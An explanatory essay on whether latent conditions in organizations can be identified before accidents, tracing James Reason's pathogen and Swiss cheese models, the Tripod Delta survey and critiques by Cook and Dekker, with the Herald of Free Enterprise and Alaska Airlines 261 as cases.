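# Whether latent conditions can be identified before an accident or only in hindsight

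## What latent conditions are and what it means to identify one in advance

A latent condition is a weakness in an organization or technical system that exists well before an accident and does no harm until other factors combine with it. Understaffing, a poor design or a timetable too tight to keep safely can each be one. The British psychologist James Reason gave the idea its best-known form around 1990, and it has since spread through aviation, nuclear power, medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill. Reason thought that organizations could find and repair these weaknesses before they hurt anyone. His critics answer that every organization is full of them, and that people recognize which ones mattered only after an accident. Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that latent conditions exist, but they disagree about whether anyone can identify them beforehand and what identifying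 them would mean.

### The parts of an accident

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished two ways people contribute to the breakdown of a complex system. An active failure is an error or deliberate breach of a rule that has an immediate bad effect. Pilots, train drivers, ships' crews, control-room staff and others in direct contact with the process commit these failures. A latent failure, Reason's term at the time for a latent condition, is a decision or action whose damaging consequences may lie dormant for years. It tends to come from people far from the machinery in time and place, such as designers, regulators and senior managers, though Reason also included maintenance staff.

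A trigger is the local event or circumstance that combines with latent conditions to start an accident. It can be an active failure, a technical fault or an unusual state of the system. One of Reason's examples is the abnormal cold on the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch. A defence is a safeguard meant to keep a hazard from causing harm. Some defences are physical, such as a barrier or an automatic shutdown, and others are procedures that help people notice a mistake and recover from it.

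In a system with several defences, one mistake almost never causes a disaster. Several things have to go wrong together, and Reason held that each of them is necessary but not enough to cause the accident alone. Each is a but-for cause, meaning that the accident would not have happened without it.

The capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise shows how these parts fit together. The Herald was a roll-on/roll-off ferry, which vehicles board and leave through large doors in the hull. On 6 March 1987 she left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with her bow doors open, flooded, and capsized just outside the harbour. *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), a British government summary, gives the official count as 193 deaths. Mr Justice Sheen, who conducted the formal investigation, reported 188 confirmed deaths in September 1987, and some accounts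 still repeat that number.

The bow doors were the most important defence because they kept the sea off the vehicle deck. The active failure was sailing with them open, an oversight that Reason attributed to a "bizarre combination of active failures" among the crew. Conditions the crew had not chosen contributed to their mistakes. They were undermanned and overworked, and managers pressed them hard to meet the schedule for docking at Dover. The docking facilities at Zeebrugge did not suit the ship, and together with an unusually high tide that evening, they left the Herald trimmed nose-down, with her bow too low in the water. In the vocabulary above, the undermanning, the schedule pressure and the unsuitable berth were latent conditions, and the tide was a trigger.

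Some of these factors pass the but-for test more easily than others. The vehicle deck would not have flooded if the doors had been shut. It is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that one more crew member or a looser timetable would have got them shut. Reason wrote that the schedule pressure "compounded" the oversight, which is milder than his general rule. The undermanning and the pressure also existed before 6 March, so if they were latent conditions at all, they were present on earlier crossings, which ended safely.

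### Where the idea came from

The British sociologist Barry Turner had reached a similar view more than ten years earlier. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) studied the public inquiries into three major disasters to find the conditions under which large organizations fail to understand what is happening to them. Certain features recurred: institutions held rigid beliefs about where danger lay, officials dismissed complaints from outsiders, and a conspicuous but lesser problem, which he called a decoy, drew attention away from the real one.

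In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which drew on inquiries into British accidents over an eleven-year span, Turner called the long period before a disaster, when its causes accumulate, the incubation period. Warning signs appear during this period, but people ignore them, misread them or come to regard them as normal. *Disaster Incubation* notes that, in Turner's account, the causes build up because people neglect them or are resigned to them, and need not be hidden or even wholly unacknowledged.

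Reason uses "latent" to mean dormant, and a dormant weakness may be easy to see. An overworked crew, for example, almost certainly knows that it is overworked.

A second, gloomier source was *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the American sociologist Charles Perrow. He argued that some technologies are dangerous because their parts both interact in ways nobody fully foresees and are so tightly coupled that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. He concluded that serious accidents in such systems are bound to happen eventually, however careful the operators are. Reason accepted much of this description and inferred that complex, tightly coupled and opaque systems will contain more latent weaknesses than simple ones. He added that fewer weaknesses may be enough to cause an accident in a simple system, because it has fewer defences.

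Reason began by studying everyday slips rather than organizations. Larouzee and Le Coze's *Good and bad reasons* (2020), a history of his models and their critics, traces his interest in error to an afternoon in the early 1970s when, flustered by a howling cat, he spooned cat food into the teapot. He spent years collecting and classifying similar slips. In a series of official reports on the disasters of the 1980s, including Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Herald, investigators looked beyond the operators to the managers and designers. In 1988 Reason compared the weaknesses in an organization to "resident pathogens", germs that a body carries without falling ill until some outside stress sets them off. He drew the comparison from his two years as a medical student.

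The Swiss cheese model, which made Reason famous, began as a sketch in a pub in 1987. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes on a napkin to represent the layers of a working organization, and Reason added holes. Rob Lee proposed the comparison with cheese in the early 1990s, and Reason published the simple version that most people know in 2000. In this version each defence is a slice, each weakness is a hole, and an accident requires holes in every slice to line up. How much of Reason's thinking comes from Turner is uncertain. Larouzee and Le Coze say only that the resident pathogens are possibly Turner's incubation period in another form.

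Wreathall also prompted the change of wording from "latent failure" to "latent condition". He explained in a 2014 interview that he wanted the change because a decision can create a weakness in a system without being an error. Suppose a company buys a ferry that suits one port, and years later moves it to a route where the ramp does not fit. Buying the ferry was not a mistake, but its design is now part of a weakness. The newer term is fairer to the people who made the decision, but it also makes the category much larger. Bad decisions are a natural place to start a search for latent failures, but latent conditions may come from good decisions too.

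### Finding, ranking and forecasting

"Identifying a latent condition in advance" can mean three things. Finding is seeing that a weakness exists. Ranking is judging which known weaknesses matter most. Forecasting is predicting an accident, either outright or as a probability over a stated period. People who disagree about latent conditions do not always mean the same one, and the Herald is a case where the answer can differ widely depending on which is meant.

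A competent safety inspector visiting the ferry company in January 1987, two months before the accident, could have counted the crew and compared the number with the work they had to do. The inspector could have timed the work from the quay to learn whether the timetable left enough time to load the ship and secure her for sea, and could have examined the berth at Zeebrugge. None of this required knowledge of the future, so someone with access and ordinary expertise could have found the main latent conditions before the ship sailed.

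Even a complete list of weaknesses would not have let the inspector forecast that on one particular evening the crew would leave the doors open and nobody would catch the mistake in time. Reason thought it virtually impossible to foresee all the local triggers of an accident, but he insisted that people could and should anticipate some of them. The tide at Zeebrugge is a good candidate for a trigger that could be anticipated, since harbour authorities work out tides far ahead. But a high tide is harmless to a ferry with closed doors, and tide tables could not show when one would coincide with the crew's mistakes.

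An inspector can forecast that a ship is more dangerous than others without saying when it will have an accident. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sound ferry has a one in ten million chance of capsizing on any crossing, and that undermanning and haste raise this to one in a hundred thousand. An undermanned, hurried ferry that makes 2,000 crossings a year then has about a 2 per cent chance of capsizing within the year, and roughly four chances in five of getting through ten years without a disaster. An inspector who predicted that it would capsize would probably be wrong, even though it is a hundred times as dangerous as a sound ferry. Nobody could confirm that difference by watching one ship. They would have to follow something like a hundred such ferries and a hundred sound ones for a year. They could then expect about two capsizings in the first group and would almost certainly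 see none in the second.

A weakness can be real, visible and serious even though most systems that have it will get through any given year without an accident. This is why someone could have found the Herald's weaknesses in advance without being able to forecast the accident.

Ranking is the hardest of the three to judge from a single case. The undermanning, the schedule and the berth now come first in any account of the Herald because the ship capsized. In January 1987 the inspector might have noted forty weaknesses, including worn equipment, out-of-date manuals and a badly run training course, and it is not obvious what would have put the undermanning, the schedule and the berth at the top. The order matters because, as Reason stressed, every organization has to divide limited money, people and time between production and safety. A manager who receives forty findings in no particular order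 may well fix the wrong ones.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias make the past a poor guide to whether latent conditions can be identified in advance. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once its outcome is known. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person who made it knew at the time. Both affect the concept of latent conditions because Turner and Reason each built their theories largely on inquiries into past disasters. Investigators start with the accident and work backwards, so they find the weaknesses that contributed to it and have little reason to record those that never did any harm. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason observed that almost any accident analysis was likely to turn up latent conditions, and that the deeper investigators dug, the more they would concentrate on them. He also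 accepted that the idea would fail if people could identify such weaknesses only in retrospect.

Accident reports alone cannot settle whether latent conditions can be identified in advance. That requires evidence recorded before the outcome was known, and it would have to answer three disputed questions. The first is whether organizations that score badly on some measure of weakness go on to have more accidents. The second is whether people who search a system before anything has gone wrong find the weaknesses that later contribute to an accident, and rank them high enough for anyone to act on them. The third is whether, when somebody did record a warning in time, a reader at that moment could have distinguished it from all the warnings that came to nothing.

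## Reason's case that latent conditions can be found in advance

At a World Bank workshop in Washington in October 1988 on why large organizations fail, Reason proposed "pathogen audits". *Why Do Complex Organizational Systems Fail?* (Rasmussen and Batstone, 1989) described these as a way of monitoring the conditions that a system's designers had relied on for its safety. The designers of a chemical plant might assume, for example, that it will always have enough trained staff and that its alarms will work. An auditor later checks whether these assumptions still hold, and managers correct any problems.

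Such an audit is worth doing only if people can recognize a weakness while it is still harmless. Reason argued that they can, most fully in his 1990 paper for the Royal Society.

Reason began with figures from nuclear power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It classed 52 per cent of them as human performance problems, 33 per cent as design faults and 7 per cent as manufacturing faults, so people were responsible for at least 92 per cent. But Reason traced only about 8 per cent of all the causes to the operators. The largest group of human performance problems, 43 per cent of them, consisted of deficient procedures or documents written long before the event. He drew a similar lesson from seven disasters, among them Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Zeebrugge, in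 *Latent errors and systems disasters*, a chapter of his book *Human Error*, published the same year.

This is decent evidence that the causes of accidents often lie far from the control room, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have spotted them early, because the analysts assigned all 387 causes after something had gone wrong.

### The five assumptions

Reason derived five assumptions from his comparison of latent failures with resident pathogens.

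The first is that the likelihood of an accident depends on the total number of pathogens in the system. Every system has some, but the more there are, the more likely it is that some set of them will combine with local triggers to cause an accident. Suppose, for example, that an accident needs three pathogens to coincide. Ten pathogens can form 120 different sets of three, and twenty can form 1,140. If every set were equally dangerous, doubling the number of pathogens would make an accident more than nine times as likely.

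If this assumption holds, removing any weakness lowers the risk, so managers hardly need to rank them. But it gives an out-of-date manual the same weight as an exhausted crew, and Reason offered no way to weight them differently. A company could halve its list of weaknesses and still leave the most dangerous ones in place.

Reason's second assumption, taken largely from Perrow, is that complex systems hold more pathogens than simple ones. Complex systems also have more defences, so a raw count of pathogens is of little use for comparing a nuclear plant with a ferry.

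Third, the higher people are in an organization, the greater their opportunity to create pathogens. A tired fitter can assemble one valve badly, while a director who halves the maintenance budget affects every valve on the site. Auditors should therefore examine senior managers' decisions closely, although those managers are also the people most able to block an audit.

Reason's argument depends mostly on the fourth assumption. Nobody can foresee every local trigger, but Reason held that people can assess resident pathogens "given adequate access and system knowledge". Larouzee and Le Coze report that he had already drawn this contrast in 1988, when he held that people can detect pathogens beforehand but often discover active errors only afterwards.

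An inspector can examine a pathogen before an accident, as with the undermanning of the Herald, because it is a state that already exists and may last for years. A trigger is an event that has not happened yet and could take any of an enormous number of forms.

Reason's two conditions are hard to meet. Access requires seeing budgets and rosters and talking to staff who are not afraid to answer. System knowledge requires understanding the work well enough to say how many people it needs. Insiders may not always have that knowledge. The sociologist Ron Westrum, who also spoke at the 1988 workshop, suggested that people in an organization that cannot act on a hazard gradually become less able to think about it. Rasmussen and Batstone inferred that heavily regulated organizations may be especially likely to develop resident pathogens, because their members will not observe these pathogens.

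Recognizing a state as a weakness can also depend on imagining the trigger. The rubber seals in Challenger's booster rockets lost their springiness in the cold. Engineers could have measured this at any time, but it looks like a danger only to someone thinking about a launch in freezing weather. Undermanning is easier to recognize, since too small a crew is a problem in almost any emergency. Reason's contrast therefore works better for weaknesses that would do harm under many triggers than for those that need a particular one.

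The fifth assumption is really a conclusion. If pathogens make accidents more likely, and people can assess pathogens but cannot foresee most triggers, then safety specialists should put more effort into finding and neutralizing pathogens and less into preventing individual errors. Reason thought they had mostly done the opposite.

### Types and tokens

Reason borrowed a distinction from philosophy to explain why this would be a better use of effort. A type is a general kind of thing, and a token is one instance of it. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden University, was the first to apply the distinction to accidents. Deficient training, for example, is a failure type. Its tokens include a worker who does not know that a tank can explode and another who is always behind with the job. Reason called these states of mind psychological precursors. Each is also a type, and its tokens are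 unsafe acts. The worker who is always behind may skip a check on Monday and prop open a fire door on Thursday.

The number of possible unsafe acts is practically unlimited, and some are so odd that nobody would think to forbid them. A manager who responds to each one with a new rule will never finish. Reason called this "tokenism", a pun on the word's usual sense. He made an exception for acts that recur in a recognizable form, such as failing to wear safety equipment, where a targeted campaign can work. For the rest, it is better to repair the type, which could in principle remove a large class of tokens at once, including those nobody had imagined.

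This lets Reason answer the objection that accidents are unpredictable. A company can prevent mistakes by improving its training, without knowing which mistakes it has prevented or when someone would have made them.

The words "in principle" matter, though, because the links between types and tokens are "many-to-many", as Reason put it. Bad training can produce haste, ignorance and low morale, but haste can also come from poor scheduling, inadequate procedures or failures of maintenance. A company that fixes its schedules may therefore find its staff as hurried as before. Reason did not estimate how many tokens fixing a type would remove.

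### Why accident statistics arrive too late

Reason described any productive organization as having five elements. Decision makers set its goals and divide up the money, and line managers carry out their plans in departments such as training and maintenance. The remaining elements are, in order, the preconditions of good work, such as reliable equipment and alert, skilled people; the work itself; and defences.

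Reason drew four feedback loops to show how safety information can return to decision makers from several of these points. The first carries reports of accidents and of injuries that keep people off work. The second carries the results of audits in which observers record unsafe acts on the job, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The third and fourth would carry information about latent failures, from the preconditions of work and from line management. Most organizations had the first loop. Where the second existed, its results usually reached only the lower supervisors. Reason wrote that the third and fourth were rarely in place, and he wanted organizations to build them.

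Reason complained that the first loop delivers "too little and too late". It is too late because the events that managers wanted to prevent have already happened. It is too little because serious accidents are rare even where danger is high. The undermanned, hurried ferry imagined earlier would have no accident in about 49 years out of 50, so its record would look almost the same as a safe ferry's.

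Reason thought this silence also distorts managers' choices. Spending on production brings quick and fairly certain results, while the results of spending on safety are uncertain, because chance plays a large part in accidents and the best news is that nothing happened. When bad news does arrive, managers may blame careless operators and point to the safety devices they have already installed.

Reason had one piece of comparative evidence that better information helps. Urban Kjellén, a Swedish safety researcher, had compared safe and unsafe companies that were alike in other respects. Top managers' concern for safety best distinguished the two groups, followed by an effective safety information system. This is better evidence for Reason's argument than any number of accident reports, because it includes safe companies. But Reason reported only the ranking, without figures, and did not say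 whether Kjellén had assessed the companies before or after their accidents.

### Blood pressure for organizations

Doctors check patients' health without waiting for a heart attack. Reason asked whether organizations have general indicators of health, comparable to white cell count or blood pressure, that would give a quick impression of their condition.

The comparison implies less than it may seem to, because an equivalent measure for organizations would show only a raised probability of an accident. A doctor cannot tell from high blood pressure which artery will fail, or when, and many people who have it never suffer a stroke. The measure is useful because a nurse can take it in minutes, in the same way for everyone, and because researchers have followed large numbers of people and found more strokes among those with high readings.

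Reason provisionally proposed two very broad signs, both concerned with top management. The first was how varied and sensitive the organization's feedback loops were. The second was how senior executives responded to the information, which he classified using a scheme from Westrum. Some organizations deny the warning: they punish the person who raised it, or keep that person on and dispute the observation. Others repair the particular fault, perhaps by replacing one dangerous machine, but refuse to consider whether the problem is wider. The best treat the fault as evidence of a wider problem and reform the whole system. An outsider could check the second sign before an accident by finding out what happened after the last few complaints.

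### The test Reason set

Reason acknowledged that the pathogen metaphor was "far from being a workable theory" and that its terms were unacceptably vague. He also compared it with a theory that had failed.

According to accident proneness theory, which dates from work published in 1919, some people are by nature more likely than others to cause accidents. In any one year, a few workers have several accidents while many have none, which fits the theory, but chance alone will produce the same pattern. If 100 accidents fall at random on 100 workers, about 37 workers will have none and about 8 will have three or more. The theory failed because the group of workers with repeated accidents kept changing. Reason described them as a club whose membership turned over rapidly, and researchers who looked for an accident-prone personality mostly found none.

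Reason accepted that his own idea would suffer a similar fate if people could identify latent failures only in retrospect, in relation to one particular accident. For the idea to have any value, someone would have to establish a general set of indicators of a system's ill health. They would also have to show that these indicators were clearly connected to accident liability, meaning how prone a system is to accidents, across a wide range of complex systems and many kinds of accident.

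An inquiry into a single disaster cannot pass this test, however thorough. A researcher would have to choose the indicators first, score many organizations on them, and then see whether those with bad scores later had more accidents.

However, a single measure of overall ill health might pass Reason's test by separating dangerous companies from safe ones, yet not show a manager which of forty weaknesses to repair first. The test covers finding latent conditions and estimating the probability of an accident, but it does little to show whether the conditions can be ranked.

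Reason chose this standard himself and published it before most of the relevant studies existed, so it is a fair one for judging the later evidence.

### Tripod, the idea as a questionnaire

When Reason set this test, he was already working on a set of indicators. In the second half of the 1980s, the oil company Shell paid for a research project called Tripod. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Shell first engaged Willem Wagenaar of Leiden University, who brought in Reason. Hudson and Jop Groeneweg were also on the team, and Groeneweg did the fieldwork for a doctoral thesis he finished in 1992. The version that surveys a site before anything goes wrong became known as Tripod Delta.

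*Hazard Analysis* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of health and safety at work, explains how the survey works. It departs on one point from Reason's 1990 paper, which sought to reduce unsafe acts by removing their psychological precursors, such as haste. The article treats states of mind as a black box that managers cannot effectively control. It focuses instead on the working environment that produces them, which it divides into eleven general failure types.

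| General failure type | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Design | The plant or a piece of equipment has a poor design |
| Hardware | Equipment and tools are in bad condition or missing |
| Procedures | Instructions are of little use, unavailable or hard to understand |
| Error-enforcing conditions | The working environment makes mistakes more likely |
| Housekeeping | People keep the workplace in poor order |
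| Training | Staff have too little training or experience |
| Incompatible goals | Safety and welfare lose out to deadlines and budgets |
| Communication | Lines of communication are poor or absent |
| Organization | Managers run the project or the company badly |
| Maintenance management | Maintenance procedures are poor or unavailable |
| Defences | Protection against hazardous situations is poor |

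Two of the eleven types are included for convenience. Maintenance management is a mixture of the other types, listed separately because maintenance plays a part in so many accidents. Defences do not help cause the initial disturbance and matter only once something has gone wrong.

Investigators can build a profile from past accidents by counting how often each type of latent condition contributed. The article describes four similar accidents in which design, procedures and incompatible goals scored high every time. Housekeeping looked like a major problem in the first accident but a minor one across all four, so a company that had studied only the first might have spent its money on tidying up. The article recommends combining data from about ten similar accidents before taking expensive measures. This is sensible advice, but it is little help to a company trying to prevent those accidents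 in the first place.

Tripod Delta does not rely on accidents to find latent conditions. Employees answer 20 yes-or-no questions for each of the eleven types, 220 in all. One question is whether, in the past three months, they went to a meeting that turned out to be cancelled. This is harmless in itself, but it means somebody failed to pass on a message, and if enough answers point the same way, the site probably has a problem with communication. The question is also about a fact that people can remember, so it is easier to answer honestly than a question about whether the site is safe.

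The designers draw the questions more or less at random from a database of several hundred, and consecutive checklists have none in common, because staff would learn the right answers if the same form were reused each year. Each set of questions has to cover the different sides of its type. The hardware questions, for example, ask about both broken and missing hardware. The designers also know how people usually answer each question, and they use this to make the checklists equally difficult.

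Each type then receives a score from 0, for little control over the problem, to 100, for a great deal. The eleven scores form the site's profile, which, unlike a plain list of weaknesses, shows managers which to tackle first. A site that scores 80 for training and 25 for procedures should start with its procedures. The profile does not show which procedure will lead to an injury, but on Reason's theory it does not need to, because the aim is to fix the type of problem as a whole.

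The ILO Encyclopaedia explains that the scores are relative to the industry average in a particular region. A site can therefore appear acceptable because other sites in its region are just as bad, and its lowest score marks the failure type on which it is furthest below average, which may not be the one most likely to cause a death. Still, Tripod Delta meets the first requirement of Reason's test by supplying a general set of indicators that people can apply before an accident. Only accident records can show whether sites with poor profiles go on to have more accidents.

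### The claim in 2000

Reason made the claim most confidently in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors in the *BMJ*. He wrote that the specific forms of active failures are often hard to foresee, but that latent conditions "can be identified and remedied before an adverse event occurs". He omitted his earlier proviso about adequate access and system knowledge, and did not repeat his 1997 worry that the search for remote causes might have gone too far. He cited no study to support the statement.

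In the article, Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time while more keep coming. He argued that it is better to build good defences and to drain the swamps where the mosquitoes breed, which represent latent conditions. He wrote that some latent conditions, such as fatigue and time pressure, provoke errors in the workplace, while others, such as an alarm that nobody trusts, create lasting weaknesses in the defences.

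Reason also gave more thought to how an organization can find its latent conditions. In 1990 he had hoped to use indicators that did not depend on an accident. Now he wrote that without detailed analysis of mishaps and near misses, which he called "free lessons", people cannot uncover the traps that catch one worker after another. A near miss comes after an error but before a disaster, so it can still give a timely warning if someone reports it. Staff will report their mistakes only if they trust their managers not to punish honest ones. Reason cited a finding that some 90 per cent of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance, which he thought similar to medical practice, were blameless.

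Reason's examples of success were nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants that did dangerous work for years with almost no catastrophes. Researchers call these high reliability organizations. People there expect to make errors and rehearse how to respond. When something small goes wrong, they assume that the fault may exist elsewhere and look for ways to reform the whole system. They are repairing a type of fault instead of a single instance, which suggests that organizations can work in the way Reason recommended. But researchers picked these organizations for their good records, much as inquiries pick companies for their disasters. To know whether these habits prevented catastrophes, researchers would also need to look for the same habits in organizations that went on to fail.

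## The objection that every organization is full of latent conditions

Accident investigators leave a matching gap, which is the first of four steps in an objection to Reason's claim:

1. Investigators study accidents, and almost never an ordinary week at a site where nothing went wrong.
2. They find latent conditions behind nearly every accident.
3. Anyone who looked as hard at a site without an accident would find latent conditions there too.
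4. Finding them therefore does not separate the sites heading for an accident from the rest.

Reason accepted the second step and part of the third, since he assumed from the start that every system carries some pathogens. He and his critics disagree about how much the third step covers. It could mean that every site has some weakness, or that every site has the weaknesses that helped sink the Herald. Only the latter, much stronger claim would make it pointless to look for those particular weaknesses.

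### Weaknesses in ordinary work

Evidence for the third step has to come from people who watched normal work. *Behind Human Error*, a book from the 1990s, describes one such case, involving an automatic controller for an intravenous drip. Physicians set it up under time pressure before heart surgery, along with dozens of other devices. One setup step appeared on a single page of a 40-page manual and had no visible connection with how the device worked, and skipping it left no sign. Observers found that physicians often skipped it and that some had never heard of it.

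Skipping the step played a part in one failure of the device, although the critical event was probably a software bug. An investigator who knew only about that failure could fairly have named the skipped step and the design that made it so easy to skip as contributing factors. But physicians repeatedly skipped the same step without harming anyone.

The book also repeats a remark by the engineer Jens Rasmussen about statistics of human error. Incident reports count only the errors that nobody caught and corrected in time, so the figures cannot show how often people make the same errors and correct them.

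Sidney Dekker's *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002) gives another example. A VIP jet with a fault in its pitch control, which tilts the nose up and down, began to oscillate violently during a descent, killing seven passengers who were not strapped in. The warning light for the fault had been on for four months. An inspector could have found the fault at any time in those months, but would have found it just as easily when explaining why the previous flight had gone well.

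Dekker also argues that written rules and actual practice never quite match. He points to work-to-rule strikes, in which air traffic controllers or customs officials bring the system to a halt by following every rule. If full compliance stops the work, people must be departing from the rules whenever the work gets done. An investigator who compares any day's work with the manual will therefore find departures, whether or not there was an accident. This argument is persuasive about rule-breaking, but it does not extend to every weakness. Understaffed crews, for example, may be common in one industry and rare in another, and researchers would have to count them to find out.

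### Cook, Dekker and the "latent offenders"

The physician Richard Cook argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems inevitably run with several flaws at once. No single flaw is enough to cause a failure, so the people who run the system regard each one as minor. Backups and the efforts of its staff keep the system working. Cook wrote that such systems normally run "in degraded mode".

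After an accident, reviewers nearly always find a history of near-disasters and conclude that someone should have recognized the danger. Cook thought this conclusion was usually based on a naive idea of how systems perform. If a hospital always has broken equipment, absent staff and workarounds, their presence on a given day doesn't warn of an accident.

Cook wrote that the main limit on getting rid of latent conditions is cost, and the second is the difficulty of seeing beforehand how a particular flaw might contribute to an accident. In the terms used earlier, people can often find the flaws but have trouble ranking them.

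He added that the mixture of flaws keeps changing as technology and working arrangements change and as people try to remove flaws. A remedy often adds another part or rule, which can create new weaknesses. Where accidents are rare, managers may alter a system several times between accidents. A list of weaknesses drawn up two years ago may therefore be out of date.

Dekker draws the same conclusion from Reason's concept of latent failures. He writes that if latent failures exist, no system is basically safe, because every system has hidden vulnerabilities however well its designers did their job. He saw this as a merit of the idea because he wanted people to stop blaming individual operators. It is an objection only if latent conditions are meant to distinguish dangerous organizations from safe ones.

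Dekker's most detailed case, in *Why we need new accident models*, is Alaska Airlines Flight 261. The MD-80 crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after the thread wore out in a screw-and-nut assembly that moves the horizontal part of the tail. For an earlier version of the aircraft, the manufacturer had recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 the interval was 700 hours. It rose to 1,000, then 1,200, then 1,600, and in 1996 it became eight months, or about 2,550 hours at Alaska Airlines. The interval between wear checks also rose, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. Each change was modest compared with the one before, and the regulator agreed to the changes in the wear checks.

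Dekker argues that nobody involved saw a hole in the defences. Mechanics did the greasing at night, high above the ground, through openings that barely admitted a hand. They did not report this because the job had always been done that way. He concludes that in very safe systems, normal work precedes accidents, rather than the incidents people expect to find. The holes are easy to find afterwards, but insiders do not recognize them as holes at the time.

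This is a good account of why people miss a slow change, but it is weaker evidence that they could not have found it. The maintenance schedules recorded every extension, and anyone who compared them could have seen that the interval had grown at least sevenfold.

It would have been harder to know that this growth mattered more than other changes. The airline had often lengthened the greasing interval by lengthening a whole maintenance check, which presumably stretched the intervals for other parts too, and most of those parts never caused a crash. Dekker chose his case because it ended in a crash, so the objection applies to him as much as to Reason. An engineer could still have given the assembly high priority because its failure would make the aircraft uncontrollable. But the designers had provided a backup, a tube running through the screw, and that failed too.

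Another worry is that investigators find latent conditions because their method requires them to look for them. Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, warned that an investigation based on Reason's model can become a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders". They thought the main factor in some accidents might be human error in the traditional sense. The model's vagueness makes such a hunt easier. Larouzee and Le Coze report that several researchers have complained that the model gives users no rule for matching slices and holes to things at a real site. Without a rule, an investigator can call almost any shortcoming a hole, and is sure to find some.

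### A thousand invented sites

Invented figures can show how much it matters whether a weakness is also common at sites that had no accident. Suppose 10 of 1,000 similar factories have a serious accident in one year. The base rate, which is the share of all the factories that have such an accident, is 1 per cent.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 factories have an accident in a year, and investigators find out-of-date procedures at all 10. If 80 per cent of the other 990 factories, or 792, also have out-of-date procedures, then 802 factories have the weakness and 10 of them had an accident, a risk of about 1.2 per cent. The risk across all 1,000 factories is 1 per cent, so an inspector who finds that a factory's procedures are out of date learns almost nothing about its chance of an accident that year.

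Suppose the investigators find exhausted night crews at only 6 of the 10. If 10 per cent of the other factories have them too, that adds 99, for a total of 105. Six accidents among 105 factories is a risk of about 5.7 per cent.

| Weakness | Factories with it | Accidents among them | Risk with it | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date procedures | 802 | 10 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Exhausted night crews | 105 | 6 | 5.7% | 0.4% |

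To judge which factories are in most danger, an investigator needs to compare how common each weakness is at factories that had accidents with how common it is at factories that did not. Out-of-date procedures are 1.25 times as common at the factories that had accidents, and exhausted crews are six times as common. Exhausted crews are therefore the stronger sign of danger, even though out-of-date procedures appear in more accident reports, ten compared with six. An investigator could not learn this from any number of accident reports alone, because they cover only the factories that had accidents.

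The zero in the table is weak evidence that out-of-date procedures contribute to accidents. If they had no effect, and 10 accidents happened at random across 1,000 factories, all 10 would still fall among the 802 factories where procedures were out of date about one time in nine. So a weakness can appear in every accident report for a year without having contributed to any of the accidents.

Even a weakness that is a good sign of danger can be a poor basis for predicting accidents. Of the 105 factories with exhausted crews, 99 get through the year safely, so an inspector who predicted an accident at each would be wrong 94 per cent of the time. To be right more often than wrong, the inspector would need a much rarer weakness. Even one found at all 10 accident sites would have to be present at fewer than 10 of the other 990 factories.

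Exhausted crews are a more useful sign over a longer period. If the yearly risks stayed the same for ten years, a factory with exhausted crews would have about a 44 per cent chance of at least one accident, against about 4 per cent for a factory without them. But this calculation holds only if the crews stay exhausted and other conditions stay the same for the whole decade, which Cook's propositions give reason to doubt.

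A common weakness can also be worth fixing. If none of the 10 accidents could have happened with up-to-date procedures, updating the procedures at all 802 factories would have prevented all 10, even though nobody could have said which factories needed it most. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends the Swiss cheese model by arguing that preventing accidents does not require predicting them.

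### Combinations

In Reason's theory, a single weakness rarely causes an accident, so an inspector might look for dangerous combinations of weaknesses. If a site has 100 known weaknesses and an accident needs three of them together, there are 161,700 possible sets of three to check. At one minute each, this would take about 2,700 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. Dekker quotes the safety researcher René Amalberti as saying that accidents in very safe systems come from combinations of factors that could not produce even a serious incident alone, so traditional safety analysis has trouble detecting them.

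The list would also change over a year and a half. Reason himself described the holes in each defence as continually opening, shutting and moving.

A competent inspector would not check every combination of latent conditions. Most combine unrelated problems, such as a torn stair carpet, a slow payroll system and an old radio manual. The inspector could start with one hazard, such as water reaching the vehicle deck of a ferry, list the defences against it, and ask what might defeat each one. With three defences and five known weaknesses in each, only 125 combinations remain. The Swiss cheese model is helpful here because it directs attention to defences between the same hazard and the same victims.

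This method works only for hazards that someone has thought of, so it would miss the unforeseen interactions that Perrow considered typical of the most dangerous technologies. A list of 125 combinations that could cause an accident also doesn't show which will cause one first, or whether any will.

### What Reason conceded

Reason, who had done as much as anyone to encourage the search for remote causes, saw much of this himself. In *Managing the Risks of Organisational Accidents* (1997), as Larouzee and Le Coze quote it, he wrote that "the pendulum may have swung too far" in attempts to trace contributions remote in time and place from the accident.

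As the factory example shows, the more remote a condition is from the accident, the more organizations tend to share it. Pressure to keep costs down, for instance, affects every ferry company in a competitive market. It may well have contributed to the loss of the Herald, but it cannot by itself explain why that ship capsized and others did not.

Reason made a larger concession in 2006, in a note he wrote with Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization. He granted that the Swiss cheese model is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods", a weakness he thought it shared with many other models, including Freud's. No crucial experiment could lead anyone to reject it, and he said he had never intended it as a scientific model on that level. The note also discussed whether accounts of accidents are orderly only because they are written in hindsight.

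The model is compatible with any result, so no result gives it much support. If investigators find latent conditions behind an accident, the model fits. If they find none, its proponents can say that the investigators may not have looked hard enough. If a site full of weaknesses goes ten years without an accident, proponents can say that the holes in its defenses have not yet lined up.

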